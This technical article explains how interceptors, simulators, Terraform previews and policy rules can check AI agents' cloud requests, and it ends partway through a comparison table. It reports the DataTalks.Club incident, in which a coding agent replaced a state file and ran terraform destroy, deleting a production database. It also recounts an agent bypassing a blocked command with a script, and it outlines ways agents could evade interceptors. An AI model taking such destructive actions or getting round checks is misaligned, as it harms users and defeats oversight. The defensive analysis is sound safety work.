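# Pre-execution simulation for AI agents with cloud permissions

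## How an agent changes cloud infrastructure, and where a check can sit

Pre-execution simulation is a safety measure for AI agents that manage cloud infrastructure. Software between the agent and the cloud provider holds back a request, tests it on a model or copy of the infrastructure, and sends it on only if the effect would be acceptable. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools. Cloud infrastructure is the databases, virtual machines, disks and networks that an organisation rents from a provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and a single request can be enough to delete any of them. The main alternative is least-privilege access control, which gives the agent's credentials only the permissions its task requires, so that the provider refuses everything else.

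*Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) argues that cloud management suits agents because the tasks are structured and repetitive and because providers already offer programmable interfaces with extensive documentation. It also warns that an agent can cause severe damage if its actions do not match what the user wants.

### The path of a request

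Suppose an engineer tells an agent to delete a database called `orders-test`. The model can only produce text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts tools, memory, permission boundaries and execution loops among the harness's parts. The harness gives the model a list of tools, and the model replies with the name of one and the arguments to pass to it, in this case perhaps `delete_database` and `orders-test`.

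Harnesses can send such calls using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside systems. Under the MCP specification's section on tool calls, *Tools* (2026), a client inside the harness sends a server a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and arguments, and the server runs the tool's code. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse any call.

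The tool's code can then reach the cloud provider in several ways. Yang and colleagues distinguish programming libraries, command-line programs, web consoles and infrastructure-as-code tools, which take a written description of the desired infrastructure and work out the necessary changes. All of these send requests to the provider's application programming interface (API) to read, create, update or delete a resource. Yang and colleagues compare the API to the system calls of an operating system, since anything the cloud lets a customer do must eventually become an API request. An agent that can run shell commands may skip the MCP server and send the same deletion from the command line.

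The request carries a credential, the secret or identity that the provider checks to decide what the caller may do. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), Identity and Access Management (IAM) performs this check. According to AWS's *How IAM works*, IAM first matches the credential to a principal, the user or role to which the account's owner has granted permissions. It then assembles the request's details: the action, the resource, the principal, environment data such as the network address and the time, and data about the resource such as its name or tags. It compares these with the applicable policies and refuses the request unless the policies allow it. If they do, the database service deletes the database. Whether any backups survive depends on the service and the options in the request.

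Nothing on that list describes the consequences of the deletion. It omits which applications read from the database, how old the last backup is and why the database is being deleted. An administrator can tag a database as production and write a policy against deleting anything with that tag, but this covers only the dangers the administrator foresaw. If the agent confuses `orders-test` with `orders-prod`, and its role is allowed to delete both, the permission check will allow either request.

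### Which requests are destructive

A destructive operation is a request that removes data or a running service and that the requester cannot undo quickly and completely. Deleting a disk is destructive if the customer cannot recover it, even though the provider's staff may be able to.

Deleting a volume (a virtual disk) is a clear example of an irreversible change. A backup makes the deletion reversible only if it is current and the caller can restore it quickly. Restoring a day-old backup still loses a day of data, and a restore that takes two days is too slow to count.

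Restarting a service is usually not destructive, because the service is back within seconds. It can still do harm, because authorised users may be unable to get at their information while the service is down. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls this denial of use and lists it separately from modification of information. A restart becomes destructive when the service kept data only in memory, or when it cannot start again, for example because someone has changed its configuration since the last start.

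Whether shrinking a cluster (a group of machines that share a workload) can be undone depends on what the machines hold. If they only compute, the operator can add them back in minutes. If their disks hold the only copy of some data, the same request destroys that data. An operation's name may not show that it destroys something. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, changing a virtual machine from the "standard" to the "spot" type looks like an edit to one setting, but Yang and colleagues report that it requires destroying the machine and creating a new one. In their tests, the agents that had to do this step by step failed at saving the old machine's image, the step that makes the deletion recoverable. Those agents ran on models of the GPT-4 generation, so their failure rates are only of historical interest. But better models will still face the hidden deletion because it is part of the cloud's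 design.

Changing a permission removes no data, and the caller can normally change it back, so it doesn't meet the definition of a destructive operation. It is dangerous because of the later requests it makes possible. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of finding out whether a user named O'Hara can get at a certain file, which means checking whether O'Hara has access, then whether O'Hara may change the file's access rule, then whether O'Hara may change who may change it, and so on. A check that stopped only destructive operations would let an agent grant itself deletion rights, so permission changes need a separate rule.

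For the volume, the service and the cluster, the answer depends on the state of the infrastructure at the time of the request, which a fixed label cannot capture. MCP has such a label, `destructiveHint`, which marks a tool as destructive rather than only additive. By default, an unlabelled tool counts as potentially destructive. Because the label applies to the tool rather than to each call, a tool that resizes clusters carries the same label whether a call adds machines or removes them. The label also does not restrict what the tool does. A server can declare a tool read-only and delete files anyway, as the standard's maintainers acknowledge in a blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

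### Two meanings of "sandbox"

Engineers use the word "sandbox" for both confinement and rehearsal. A confining sandbox limits what an agent can touch while it works. The one in *Agentao* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, restricts shell commands and access to files. A rehearsal sandbox lets an agent try an action before doing it for real. For example, Yang and colleagues propose that an agent told to update a company's network gateways first create a new gateway in a test account and try its plan there.

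Confining an agent does little to control its cloud requests. An operator can lock the agent into a container with no view of the host's files, but if the container has network access and a valid credential, a deletion request leaves it like any other web traffic, and the damage happens at the provider. Pre-execution simulation is a form of rehearsal. It tries one specific proposed action somewhere harmless, such as an emulator that imitates the provider's interfaces on a local machine, or a digital twin, a simplified running replica of one particular system. It differs from the rehearsal Yang and colleagues have in mind, which the agent uses to find a plan that works, because a safety check has to run whether or not the agent asks for it.

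### Intercept, simulate, judge

The sequence begins with an interceptor, which receives the agent's request before the cloud does. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) contrasts prospective checks, which evaluate an action before the call, with retrospective checks, which work from logs and can raise an alarm but cannot prevent the action. An alarm comes too late for a deletion, so the interceptor has to make the agent wait. The design in *Before the Tool Call* (2026) does this with a blocking hook, which keeps the tool from running until the check returns its decision.

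The simulator then applies the request to its model. In the case of the mistaken call for `orders-prod`, suppose the model's inventory lists three services that connect to the database and a last backup from six hours ago. The simulator would predict that removing the database would make the three services fail and permanently lose six hours of orders. The predicted state is *M*(*s*, *a*), where *s* is the present state of the infrastructure, *a* is the proposed action and *M* is the simulator. The prediction can be wrong because *s* is out of date or because *M* treats *a* differently from the real cloud. Either error lowers the simulation's fidelity, which is how closely its result matches what the real system would do.

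A predicted state is only a description. "Database absent, three services down" is a disaster if the engineer meant the test copy, and exactly the desired result if the company is closing those services. The verdict has to come from a policy rule, a written condition that turns a request, or its simulated effect, into a decision to let the request execute, block it or ask a person. *Agentao* writes the decision as a function

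*D*: *T* × *A* × Σ × *P* → {allow, prompt, deny},

where *T* stands for the tools, *A* for their arguments, Σ for the state of the running agent system and *P* for the active policy. Simulation would add the predicted state of the infrastructure as a further input. A rule could then be "ask a person if the action loses data that no backup holds", where a rule without simulation would have to cover every call to `delete_database`.

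Even a perfect prediction of what an action will do may not be enough to decide whether to allow it. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) is a specification that its author has not built or tested as a system. It sorts actions by the information needed to judge them. Some are always forbidden, such as dropping a production database. Others depend on context. Deleting records, for example, looks dangerous in isolation but is correct if the user asked the agent to clean up test data. A simulator doesn't have the user's request unless someone supplies it.

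When the rule doesn't settle a request, it can pass the decision to a person. However, Errico notes that agents can make hundreds of tool calls a minute and cites research in which human approval becomes a formality under such a load. Showing the reviewer the simulated effect might help, since "three services will lose their database" is easier to judge than a line of API syntax, but only if the rules settle most requests without a person.

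### Complete mediation and the reference monitor

All of this protects the database only if the agent cannot bypass it, a problem that computer security researchers took up about fifty years ago. Saltzer and Schroeder describe protection as a wall around each object, with a guarded door. Two of their eight design principles matter most for comparing simulation with access control. Least privilege requires every program and user to have only the privileges the job needs, which limits the damage from an accident or error. Complete mediation requires a check of every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. A system can satisfy one principle and still violate the other, either by checking every request against overly broad permissions or by setting strict permissions but leaving a way around the check.

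Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that remember the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind it may have changed. The verdict on a simulation can become outdated in the same way. If another engineer connects a fourth service to the database between the simulation and the real request, the verdict is based on infrastructure that has since changed.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) had already defined the guard more exactly. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson's panel assumed that one of them might be hostile. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference that a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism that implements it must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse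 and test completely. Anderson tested a contemporary operating system, GCOS III, against these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The whole operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify.

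An interceptor in the agent's harness meets these requirements only in part. The hook in *Before the Tool Call* runs in the platform, outside the code that parses the model's output, so it still checks a deletion that hostile text has persuaded the model to request. But an agent that can execute code can also write a program that calls the API directly, or alter the environment in which the hook runs. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* therefore treats interception as an assumption about the architecture, "not a proven invariant". Checks placed elsewhere have different gaps. In Errico's comparison, a network gateway catches every call in the tool protocol but misses direct web requests and shell commands. A monitor in the operating system's kernel is the hardest to evade, but without extra decryption it can detect only an encrypted connection to the provider and cannot tell a deletion from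 a query. Calls made by any of these routes must still pass the provider's own permission check, which the agent cannot alter unless its role allows it to change permissions.

Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished protection from features that only prevent mistakes, and an interceptor that the agent can bypass is one of those features. It is still useful when an agent makes a mistake on the usual route, but much less so when an agent is refused and tries another route. A designer can close part of this gap by giving the credential to the interceptor instead of the agent. A request that bypasses the interceptor then fails because it has no valid credential, provided that the agent can't get another one.

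The requirement of small size is harder to satisfy. A permission check compares a request with a set of policies, while a simulator has to imitate cloud services. Yang and colleagues observe that providers barely disclose how these services work internally, so nobody can test the imitation completely. A designer can allow the simulator to block a request or send it to a person, but not to override a refusal by the access policies. An error in the simulator may then let through a harmful action that the policies already allowed, but it cannot widen the agent's permissions. If the simulator crashes or does not recognise a request, the interceptor should refuse the request, following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, under which access needs a positive reason.

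## The DataTalks.Club deletion and what a Terraform preview shows

Many infrastructure tools can preview a change, reporting what it would do without making it. A preview can take the simulator's place in the sequence of intercept, simulate and judge, as long as something reads it in time to stop the change. Terraform, HashiCorp's infrastructure-as-code tool, works out a preview before it changes anything. In February 2026, an AI agent used Terraform to delete the live database of an online course platform. Terraform had to list the resources before deleting them, but the command ran without waiting for anyone to read the list.

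### Configuration, state file and live infrastructure

A Terraform user starts by writing a configuration, a set of text files that describe the infrastructure the user wants. A simplified block for the production database in the earlier example might look like this:

```
resource "aws_db_instance" "orders_prod" {
  engine            = "postgres"
  instance_class    = "db.t3.medium"
  allocated_storage = 100
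}
```

The block defines one PostgreSQL database on AWS with 100 gigabytes of storage. Terraform identifies the database by the address `aws_db_instance.orders_prod`, but AWS uses its own identifier, so Terraform uses a state file to record which AWS object belongs to which block. According to HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, early prototypes had no state file and tagged the cloud objects instead, but some resources and providers do not support tags. The state file also holds each resource's last known settings and the dependencies between resources, which Terraform needs to delete them in the right order.

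By default, Terraform stores the state file as `terraform.tfstate` in the folder where the user runs Terraform. HashiCorp's *State* recommends remote storage because a local file is hard to share and easy to lose. If a user copies the configuration to a new computer but forgets the state file, Terraform has no record that the infrastructure exists.

According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, `terraform plan` first queries the provider for the current settings of the objects recorded in the state, a step called refreshing. It then compares the configuration with the refreshed state and proposes actions that would make the real objects match the configuration. If the configuration contains the `orders_prod` block but the state has no matching object, Terraform proposes creating a database. If the state contains the database but someone has removed the block, Terraform proposes deleting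 the database. If both contain it with different settings, Terraform proposes updating the database, or deleting it and creating a new one when the provider cannot make the change in place.

Terraform refreshes only the objects in its state file and does not search the AWS account for others. If a database exists at AWS but not in the state file, Terraform leaves it out of the comparison and plans to create a second one. HashiCorp's tutorial *Create a Terraform plan* shows the same behaviour in a harmless setting, where the state is empty and the plan lists all four resources in the configuration for creation.

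Users can also turn refreshing off. HashiCorp reports that its larger customers often do, because each query takes hundreds of milliseconds and providers limit how many requests they accept. Terraform then relies on the settings it last stored, so the plan can miss changes made outside Terraform since then.

In destroy mode, Terraform plans to delete every object recorded in its state, regardless of what the configuration specifies, and leave the state empty. The usual way to start it is `terraform destroy`, shorthand for `terraform apply -destroy`. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* recommends it for cleaning up temporary development infrastructure and notes that people will rarely want to use it on long-lived objects in production.

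### Saved plans, approval and unknown values

By default, `terraform plan` only prints the proposed changes. The next `terraform apply` makes a new plan, which can differ if the infrastructure has changed in between. The `-out` option also saves the plan to a file. If the user passes that file to `terraform apply`, Terraform carries out only the actions in it. This allows one person or program to approve exactly the changes that another will make.

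Without a saved plan, `terraform apply` shows its new plan and waits for someone to type "yes". The `-auto-approve` option skips that wait, even for deletions. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* advises anyone who uses this option in automation to create and review a plan first, and to make sure that nobody can change the infrastructure outside Terraform. Terraform runs a saved plan without a prompt because it treats passing the plan file as approval. An agent with the credentials to run both `terraform plan` and `terraform apply` can therefore approve its own changes.

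Some values in a plan are unknown until it is applied. AWS assigns a new server's network address when it creates the server, so the plan lists the address as "known after apply". A check that runs on the plan cannot tell whether that address will be acceptable. This matters less for deletions, because a deleted object has no future settings and the plan includes its last known ones.

The plan doesn't show how the rest of the organisation uses a resource. For `orders-prod`, it would list one database for deletion, along with its engine and size. It would not show that the last backup is six hours old, or that three services connect to the database, unless Terraform also manages those connections. A policy rule that depends on such facts requires another data source.

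Plan files can also contain secrets. In HashiCorp's tutorial, a password-like value is marked as sensitive, so Terraform hides it in the printed output but still writes it to the plan file in plain text. Anyone who sends plan files to an agent or an outside checking service may be sending passwords too.

### A policy rule that blocks the deletion of a database

Suppose an agent tidies up the configuration and removes the `orders_prod` block because it looks unused. It then runs `terraform plan -out tfplan`. The printed summary is "0 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy". A second command, `terraform show -json tfplan`, converts the saved plan into JSON, a text format that other programs can read. Under the heading `resource_changes`, the converted plan would contain an entry like this one, with most of the settings left out:

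```
{
  "address": "aws_db_instance.orders_prod",
  "type": "aws_db_instance",
  "change": {
    "actions": ["delete"],
    "before": { "engine": "postgres", "allocated_storage": 100 },
    "after": null
  },
  "action_reason": "delete_because_no_resource_config"
}
```

The reason code means Terraform has a record of the database but found no block for it in the configuration. A replacement would have two actions, `delete` and `create`, in either order. HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* explains that the format lists both so that a program can find every deletion by searching for `delete`.

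The program that looks for it can be Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source rule engine which, despite its name, is not an AI agent. Its rules are short pieces of code:

```
package terraform.databases

deny contains msg if {
  some r in input.plan.resource_changes
  r.type == "aws_db_instance"
  "delete" in r.change.actions
  msg := sprintf("%v: this plan deletes a database", [r.address])
}
```

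The rule checks the planned changes and produces a message for each AWS database whose actions include `delete`. Here it produces one message, naming `aws_db_instance.orders_prod`. HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service for running Terraform, can apply such rules to every run. According to HashiCorp's *Define Open Policy Agent policies for HCP Terraform*, the service gives the rule the plan combined with details of the run, and counts an empty result as a pass. This result contains a message, so the plan fails the rule. If the administrator has made the rule mandatory, the run stops before Terraform deletes the database.

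An advisory rule would only have displayed a warning. A user with permission to manage policy overrides can override even a mandatory OPA rule, according to HashiCorp's *View policy enforcement results*, so an agent must not have that permission.

The rule above also catches only the one resource type it names. AWS's clustered databases have a different type in Terraform, `aws_rds_cluster`, so deleting one would pass. A worked example in Open Policy Agent's *Terraform* has the same weakness. It uses points to estimate a plan's blast radius, meaning the services and data that one action can damage. Deleting a group of automatically scaled servers adds 100 points and creating one adds 10. Deleting a single server adds 10 and creating one adds 1. The policy authorises a plan if its total is under 30 and it changes no permissions. A plan that creates one group and one server scores 11 and passes,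 while one that creates three groups and one server scores 31 and fails.

A plan that only deletes the production database scores 0 because the example has no entry for databases, so the policy would authorise it. The policy's check for permission changes has a similar gap. It matches only the resource type `aws_iam`, but Terraform's types for AWS permissions have longer names, such as `aws_iam_role`. These are oversights in a teaching example, and a careful author would fix them. It would still be safer to send a plan to a person whenever it deletes a resource type that has no entry.

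HashiCorp has announced a public beta of a rule framework called Terraform policy, or `tfpolicy`. InfoQ (2026) reports that the company prefers it to Sentinel, an older framework that it still supports. Administrators can make a `tfpolicy` rule mandatory, with no override. When a plan deletes a resource, the rule can read the resource's current settings, so it could allow the deletion of databases tagged as test copies and block the rest. This check can run before the deletion because the relevant settings are already on record. If a rule depends on a value that is unknown at planning time, the check runs after the change. HashiCorp's *Terraform policy* explains that the service then notifies the team, and someone has to repair the problem by hand.

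### How the agent deleted the course platform

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, a community that runs free courses on data engineering and machine learning. Its course platform, which he managed with Terraform, kept two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries in a database on AWS. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* describes how he lost the database while using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move the website of a second project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. The agent advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he told it to add the new site to the existing Terraform setup so that both could share a private network, which he thought would save $5 to $10 a month.

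At about 10 p.m. on 26 February 2026, Grigorev let the agent run `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply`. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. He noticed a long list of resources being created, even though the infrastructure already existed, and asked the agent why. It replied that Terraform had no record of any existing infrastructure. Grigorev cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some duplicate resources.

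He asked the agent to use AWS's command-line program to find the duplicates and delete only those. The agent reported that it had found them and was deleting them. Meanwhile, Grigorev went to the old computer, archived its Terraform folder, including the state file, and copied the archive to the new machine. He pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the old resources with the new ones. He did not notice that the agent had unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one.

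The agent then gave up on deleting the duplicates individually. It wrote that it would run `terraform destroy`, which would be "cleaner and simpler" because Terraform had created the resources. That seemed logical to Grigorev, and he did not stop it. But the state file now described the production platform. At about 11 p.m. Terraform deleted the database, the private network, the cluster that ran the application, the load balancers and the bastion host, which administrators use to reach the private network. Grigorev found out when the course website stopped loading.

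Grigorev expected to restore the database from its nightly snapshot. AWS's event log showed that one had been made at 2 a.m. that day, but he couldn't open it. AWS support later confirmed that the deletion had covered the snapshots as well as the database, as the request had specified. Grigorev had to buy a higher level of support to get a quick answer, which added about 10 per cent to his AWS bill. Support replied in about 40 minutes and found a snapshot he couldn't see. After a 40-to-60-minute call, a support engineer passed the case to an internal team, and AWS restored the snapshot about 24 hours after the deletion.

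The recovered database had 1,943,200 rows in the table of course answers alone. Grigorev calls the database fully restored. If AWS used the 2 a.m. snapshot, the copy would have lacked anything students submitted in the 21 hours before the deletion. He does not discuss this possible gap. The deletion still counts as destructive because Grigorev could not recover the data himself and had to consider that it might be gone for good.

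Rootly's interview with Grigorev, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, matches his post on the main sequence of events and adds some details. The first plan listed about a hundred resources, when he had expected five or six. He was running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission checks, so the agent was applying the plan while he was still reading it. He also recalls telling the agent not to touch the production resources and to show him the list of duplicates before deleting them.

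The two accounts differ on Grigorev's part in the final command. In the post, he did not stop the agent. In the interview, the agent proposed `terraform destroy` and he thought "Let's nuke it". Rootly's summary lists his approval as one of the causes. He may have agreed in words or only watched, but no prompt required him to decide. The post's timeline attributes the deletion to an "auto-approve command", which fits the interview's description of an agent working without permission checks. In both accounts the responsibility is Grigorev's, and in the post he writes that delegating the plan, apply and destroy commands to the agent "removed the last safety layer".

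### What a destroy preview would have changed

Terraform makes a plan before it destroys anything, so it must have listed the production resources to destroy that night. If Grigorev had asked for `terraform plan -destroy` just before the deletion, with the old state file already in place, he would have seen the same list. It would have shown the database, network, cluster, load balancers and bastion host, each with its settings and AWS identifier, and the total number of resources to destroy. The plan would have correctly predicted the command's effect.

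The list would probably have contained no duplicates. The state file that recorded them was no longer in place, so `terraform destroy` could not find any that remained. A reader who compared the list with the task would have seen that the command was about to delete the wrong resources and miss the duplicates it was meant to remove.

The loss of the snapshots would have been harder to spot. In Terraform's AWS plugin, one setting controls whether a final snapshot is made before a database is deleted, and another controls whether its automated backups are deleted too. A destroy plan lists both among dozens of other settings. Grigorev says in the interview that he didn't know AWS deletes a database's backups along with it, so he might have read those lines without understanding them.

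Somebody had to read the list and be able to stop the command, and only Grigorev could do that. He had questioned the hundred unexpected resources an hour earlier, which is some evidence that he would have caught the mistake. But this time he believed the command was removing duplicates, which plausibly explained a long list of deletions. The duplicates came from the same configuration as the originals, so both sets had the same addresses inside Terraform. To tell them apart, he would have had to check the AWS identifiers or notice that the list was longer than an interrupted command could account for. It was also late in the evening, and he was only half watching.

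An automatic rule applies the same check even when a human reviewer is tired or assumes the list is harmless. The rule above would have flagged the production database and failed the plan. It would also have failed a plan to delete a duplicate database, if the interrupted command had created one, leaving Grigorev to decide whether to override it. A better rule for this case would compare the identifiers of the databases in the plan with a list of production databases kept outside the Terraform folder. Swapping the state file could not have defeated this check, because the identifiers come from AWS.

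The harder problem is making sure that the rule runs. HCP Terraform applies its rules to its own runs, but Grigorev's agent was running Terraform on his laptop with a local state file. He could have put a checking script in front of the command there, but the agent could have avoided it by calling Terraform directly or by using AWS's command-line program, which makes no Terraform plan and which the agent had used for deletions earlier that evening. Grigorev is sceptical of blocking individual commands. He repeats a story he saw on Twitter in which someone stopped OpenAI's Codex agent from running a file-deletion command, and the agent wrote a Python script that did the same thing. The story is second-hand, but his own agent could have done the same.

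### Why the wrong state file misleads

The evening's first plan correctly described what Terraform would do, but it could still mislead a reader about the AWS account. Terraform had no state file, so it planned to create about a hundred resources and delete none, and it then began creating them. Anyone who read the plan as a description of the account would have concluded that the account was empty, when the production platform was running in it. A rule against deletions would have allowed this plan. A points system might have blocked it because of the number of new resources, if it assigned points to those resource types.

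In the notation *M*(*s*, *a*), the error was in *s*. Terraform takes its list of existing objects from the state file, and refreshing cannot add objects missing from that file.

A preview made too early would have been worse than none. If Grigorev had asked for a destroy preview while the folder still held the new state file, it would have listed only the duplicates, and he would have had good reason to approve. If the agent had then unpacked the archive and run `terraform destroy`, Terraform would have made a new plan from the production state and deleted the platform, which was not on the list he approved. Applying a saved plan avoids this, because Terraform carries out only the actions in the plan file and rejects the file if the state has changed since it was made.

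Grigorev's safeguards deal with several of these weaknesses. He moved the state file to S3, AWS's file storage service, so it no longer depends on which computer he uses. He stopped the agent from running Terraform commands or writing files. The agent can still help generate a plan, but he reviews each plan and runs the commands himself. He also turned on deletion protection both in Terraform and at AWS. The AWS setting is more useful against an agent that changes tools, because it blocks deletion of the database whether the request comes from Terraform or the command line. Someone can still switch the protections off from the command line, as Grigorev points out, but they would have to do so deliberately before deleting the database.

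He took other measures in case a deletion happens anyway. He made backups that Terraform does not manage, including copies in S3. Each night, after AWS makes its regular backup, a scheduled program creates a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. Another program runs a simple query to check that the restored data is usable, then stops the database and keeps it as a spare until the next night. In the interview he says he also moved the new site to a separate Terraform project. He kept both projects in one AWS account because separate accounts seemed like too much work for one person, though he would separate them if he had a larger team.

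### What other providers' previews calculate

Some previews do not depend on a state file as Terraform's does. AWS's infrastructure-as-code service, CloudFormation, can produce a change set, which compares a new template with an existing group of resources. It lists what CloudFormation would add, modify or remove and marks the modifications that would replace a resource. An ordinary change set works from the templates, so it can miss changes that someone made by hand, and the update may still fail. Azure's what-if operation compares a template with the live resources and needs no state file. Azure keeps resources that the template does not mention in its default, incremental mode, but deletes them in complete mode, where the preview marks them for deletion. What-if can report changes that will not happen, for example when a template omits a setting that Azure fills in by default.

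Kubernetes, a system for running applications in containers, has a server-side dry run that tests a single request. The server checks the caller's permission, validates the request, applies its defaults and admission rules, and returns the object it would have stored. Because it stores nothing, the parts of Kubernetes that react to changes do not respond. A dry run of deleting a namespace, a named group of resources, confirms that the server would accept the request but does not list everything the deletion would remove.

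The `DryRun` option in EC2, AWS's service for virtual machines, calculates even less. When a caller adds it to a request to terminate a machine, AWS returns one code if the caller has the necessary permission and another if not. The reply contains no information about the machine's data or the services that run on it.

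## Shadow Executor: interception, a local emulator and written rules

Terraform's preview could have protected DataTalks.Club only if something had made the agent wait for a decision on it. Shadow Executor, an open-source tool from 2026, adds this step. It intercepts an agent's tool calls, simulates them locally, checks them against written policy rules and logs each decision.

Visus Agent Sandbox is almost certainly a new name for Shadow Executor. The documentation for both contains the same demo, with the same rule number and invented database. The Visus instructions still use a function called `createShadowExecutorTool`. They also contain the word `visus-sandboxutor`, which would result from replacing "shadow-exec" with "visus-sandbox" in "shadow-executor". The Visus page credits Leo Roongrunchai Chongolnee of a company called Lateos, and describes the deletion of a production database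 at the company PocketOS as the tool's inspiration.

### The published demo, step by step

In the demo from Shadow Executor's *Quickstart Guide*, an agent tries to delete a production database on RDS, Amazon's managed database service. The request specifies the service `rds`, the operation `DeleteDBInstance`, the database `prod-customer-data` and the tags `Environment=production` and `Tier=critical`.

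Each of the agent's tools has a handler, the function that runs when the model calls the tool. As Shadow Executor's *API Reference* explains, a developer passes this handler to `wrapToolHandler` and gives the agent the wrapped version. When the agent calls the tool, the wrapper first turns the tool's name and arguments into a standard record, called an `AgentAction`, for later steps to check. If those steps block the action, the agent receives an error and the original handler never runs.

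The tool then scores the action for indirect prompt injection, an attack in which instructions hidden in a document, email or web page lead an agent to do something its user did not ask for. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the demo's request gets 0.00, with the label "CLEAN". Shadow Executor's *IPI Detector API* lists three scoring rules:

- More than 500 characters of Base64, an encoding that can disguise text, scores 0.6.
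- Invisible "zero-width" characters score 0.8.
- A destructive operation on a resource with no `Environment` tag scores 0.4.

None of these applies to the demo's request. But the detector examines only the action, not the documents the agent has read. If the agent had read a malicious web page containing instructions to delete this database, it could have sent an identical request, which would still have scored 0.00.

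The demo then runs the simulation, for which it prints only "LOCAL MOCK" and a time of 12 milliseconds. A mock imitates a service's replies without running the service. The output doesn't include a predicted state, a list of affected applications or any information about backups. According to Shadow Executor's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the tool uses in-memory mocks unless the user also installs LocalStack, an AWS emulator. A simulation on LocalStack takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, so the 12-millisecond time also suggests a mock.

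The policy engine then checks the rules from top to bottom and applies the first one that matches. Here that is SE-001, which blocks a request when the service is `rds`, the operation is `DeleteDBInstance` and the database has the tag `Environment=production`. The request meets all three conditions, so the tool blocks it and logs the decision with an HMAC, a signature calculated from the log entry and a secret key. If someone without the key edits the entry, the signature no longer matches. The key is in an environment variable, so an agent that can read the variable could forge entries. Each entry is also signed separately, so someone could delete a whole entry unnoticed unless the tool links the entries in some other way.

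### The rule would have worked without the simulation

SE-001 uses only information that is in the `AgentAction` record before the simulation starts, so the demo would have ended the same way without a simulation. Shadow Executor's *Policy Engine API* lists the fields a rule can match: the service, the operation, the resource's identifier, its tags, and the injection score and category. None of them contains the simulator's prediction. Users can set `simulation_mode` to `none` and keep the rules running. The basic example in the API reference passes a database deletion to the policy engine without simulating it, and stops if the engine returns `BLOCK`.

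In a sample result from Shadow Executor's *Simulation Fidelity Matrix*, the simulator predicts the outcome `DatabaseDeleted`, which is already obvious from the name `DeleteDBInstance`. A useful prediction would include consequences that the name leaves out, such as lost data and failing services, and the policy language would need a field for them.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety, assigns simulation and enforcement to different stages of an agent's work. The simulator helps the agent plan by predicting the outcomes of its options, while permission gates and sandboxes control the actions themselves. Shadow Executor runs a simulator and then a gate just before the action, but the gate doesn't use the simulator's result, so the system is effectively a rule-based interceptor. That can still be valuable, since few agents have a good reason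 to delete a production database, but AWS can also enforce rules itself, and the interceptor has to be compared with those.

### The equivalent AWS rule, and a database without a tag

An administrator could get nearly the same protection by attaching this policy to the agent's role at AWS:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "DenyProductionDatabaseDeletion",
    "Effect": "Deny",
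    "Action": "rds:DeleteDBInstance",
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": {
        "aws:ResourceTag/Environment": "production"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The `Version` line gives the version of AWS's policy language. The statement denies any request to delete an RDS database tagged `Environment=production`, even if another policy allows it. If the tag name in the condition is misspelt, the rule will have no effect, so the administrator should first test it on a disposable database with the production tag.

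Both rules stop the deletion in the demo. The AWS rule also covers requests that don't pass through the wrapper, as long as they use the same role, and AWS looks up the database's tags in its own records. In Shadow Executor, tags are an optional field in the action record, and the function that builds the record from an MCP call receives only the tool's name and arguments. A real `DeleteDBInstance` request doesn't include the database's tags, so unless other code looks them up, SE-001 could miss even a correctly tagged production database. The demo avoids this problem because its prepared request already contains the tags.

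Suppose nobody tagged `prod-customer-data`. SE-001 then does not match. If no other rule matches either, the tool falls back on `LOG_ONLY`, which records the action and lets it proceed, according to Shadow Executor's *Policy Reference*. The missing tag raises the injection score to 0.4, but the sample policy from Visus Agent Sandbox blocks only at 0.7 or above, so the database is deleted. The AWS rule's condition isn't met either, so AWS deletes the database if another policy allows the agent to do so.

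The tag `Environment=Production`, with a capital P, would also get past both rules, because their comparisons are case-sensitive. In Shadow Executor this mistake is worse than having no tag, because the detector checks only that an `Environment` tag exists, so the score falls back to zero.

A safer rule would block the deletion of any database not tagged as a test copy. In the AWS policy, the administrator would change `StringEquals` to `StringNotEquals` and `production` to `test`. AWS counts a missing tag as "not equal", so it would refuse to delete an untagged database. Shadow Executor has no `ALLOW` action, but two rules in the right order have the same effect. The first applies `LOG_ONLY` to deletions of databases tagged `test`, and the second blocks all other database deletions. If someone forgets a tag, the result is a refused request instead of a lost database. The agent must not be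 able to change tags, or it could label a production database as a test copy and then delete it.

The policy reference also suggests ending a policy with a catch-all rule that blocks everything no earlier rule matched. This would satisfy Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, but the rule as published may not work. It sets the service to `"*"`, while the policy engine's documentation describes wildcards for operations and resources only. If the engine follows that description, the rule matches only a service named `*`. Leaving out the `service` line should fix this, since the field is optional.

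### What each interception point can miss

An interceptor can be a wrapper around individual tools, a hook that a coding agent runs before every tool call, a network proxy, or a broker that alone holds the cloud credentials. The table lists what each interceptor would receive if the agent sent the same database deletion in four different ways.

| How the agent deletes the database | Tool wrapper | Coding-agent hook | Network proxy | Credential broker |
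|---|---|---|---|---|
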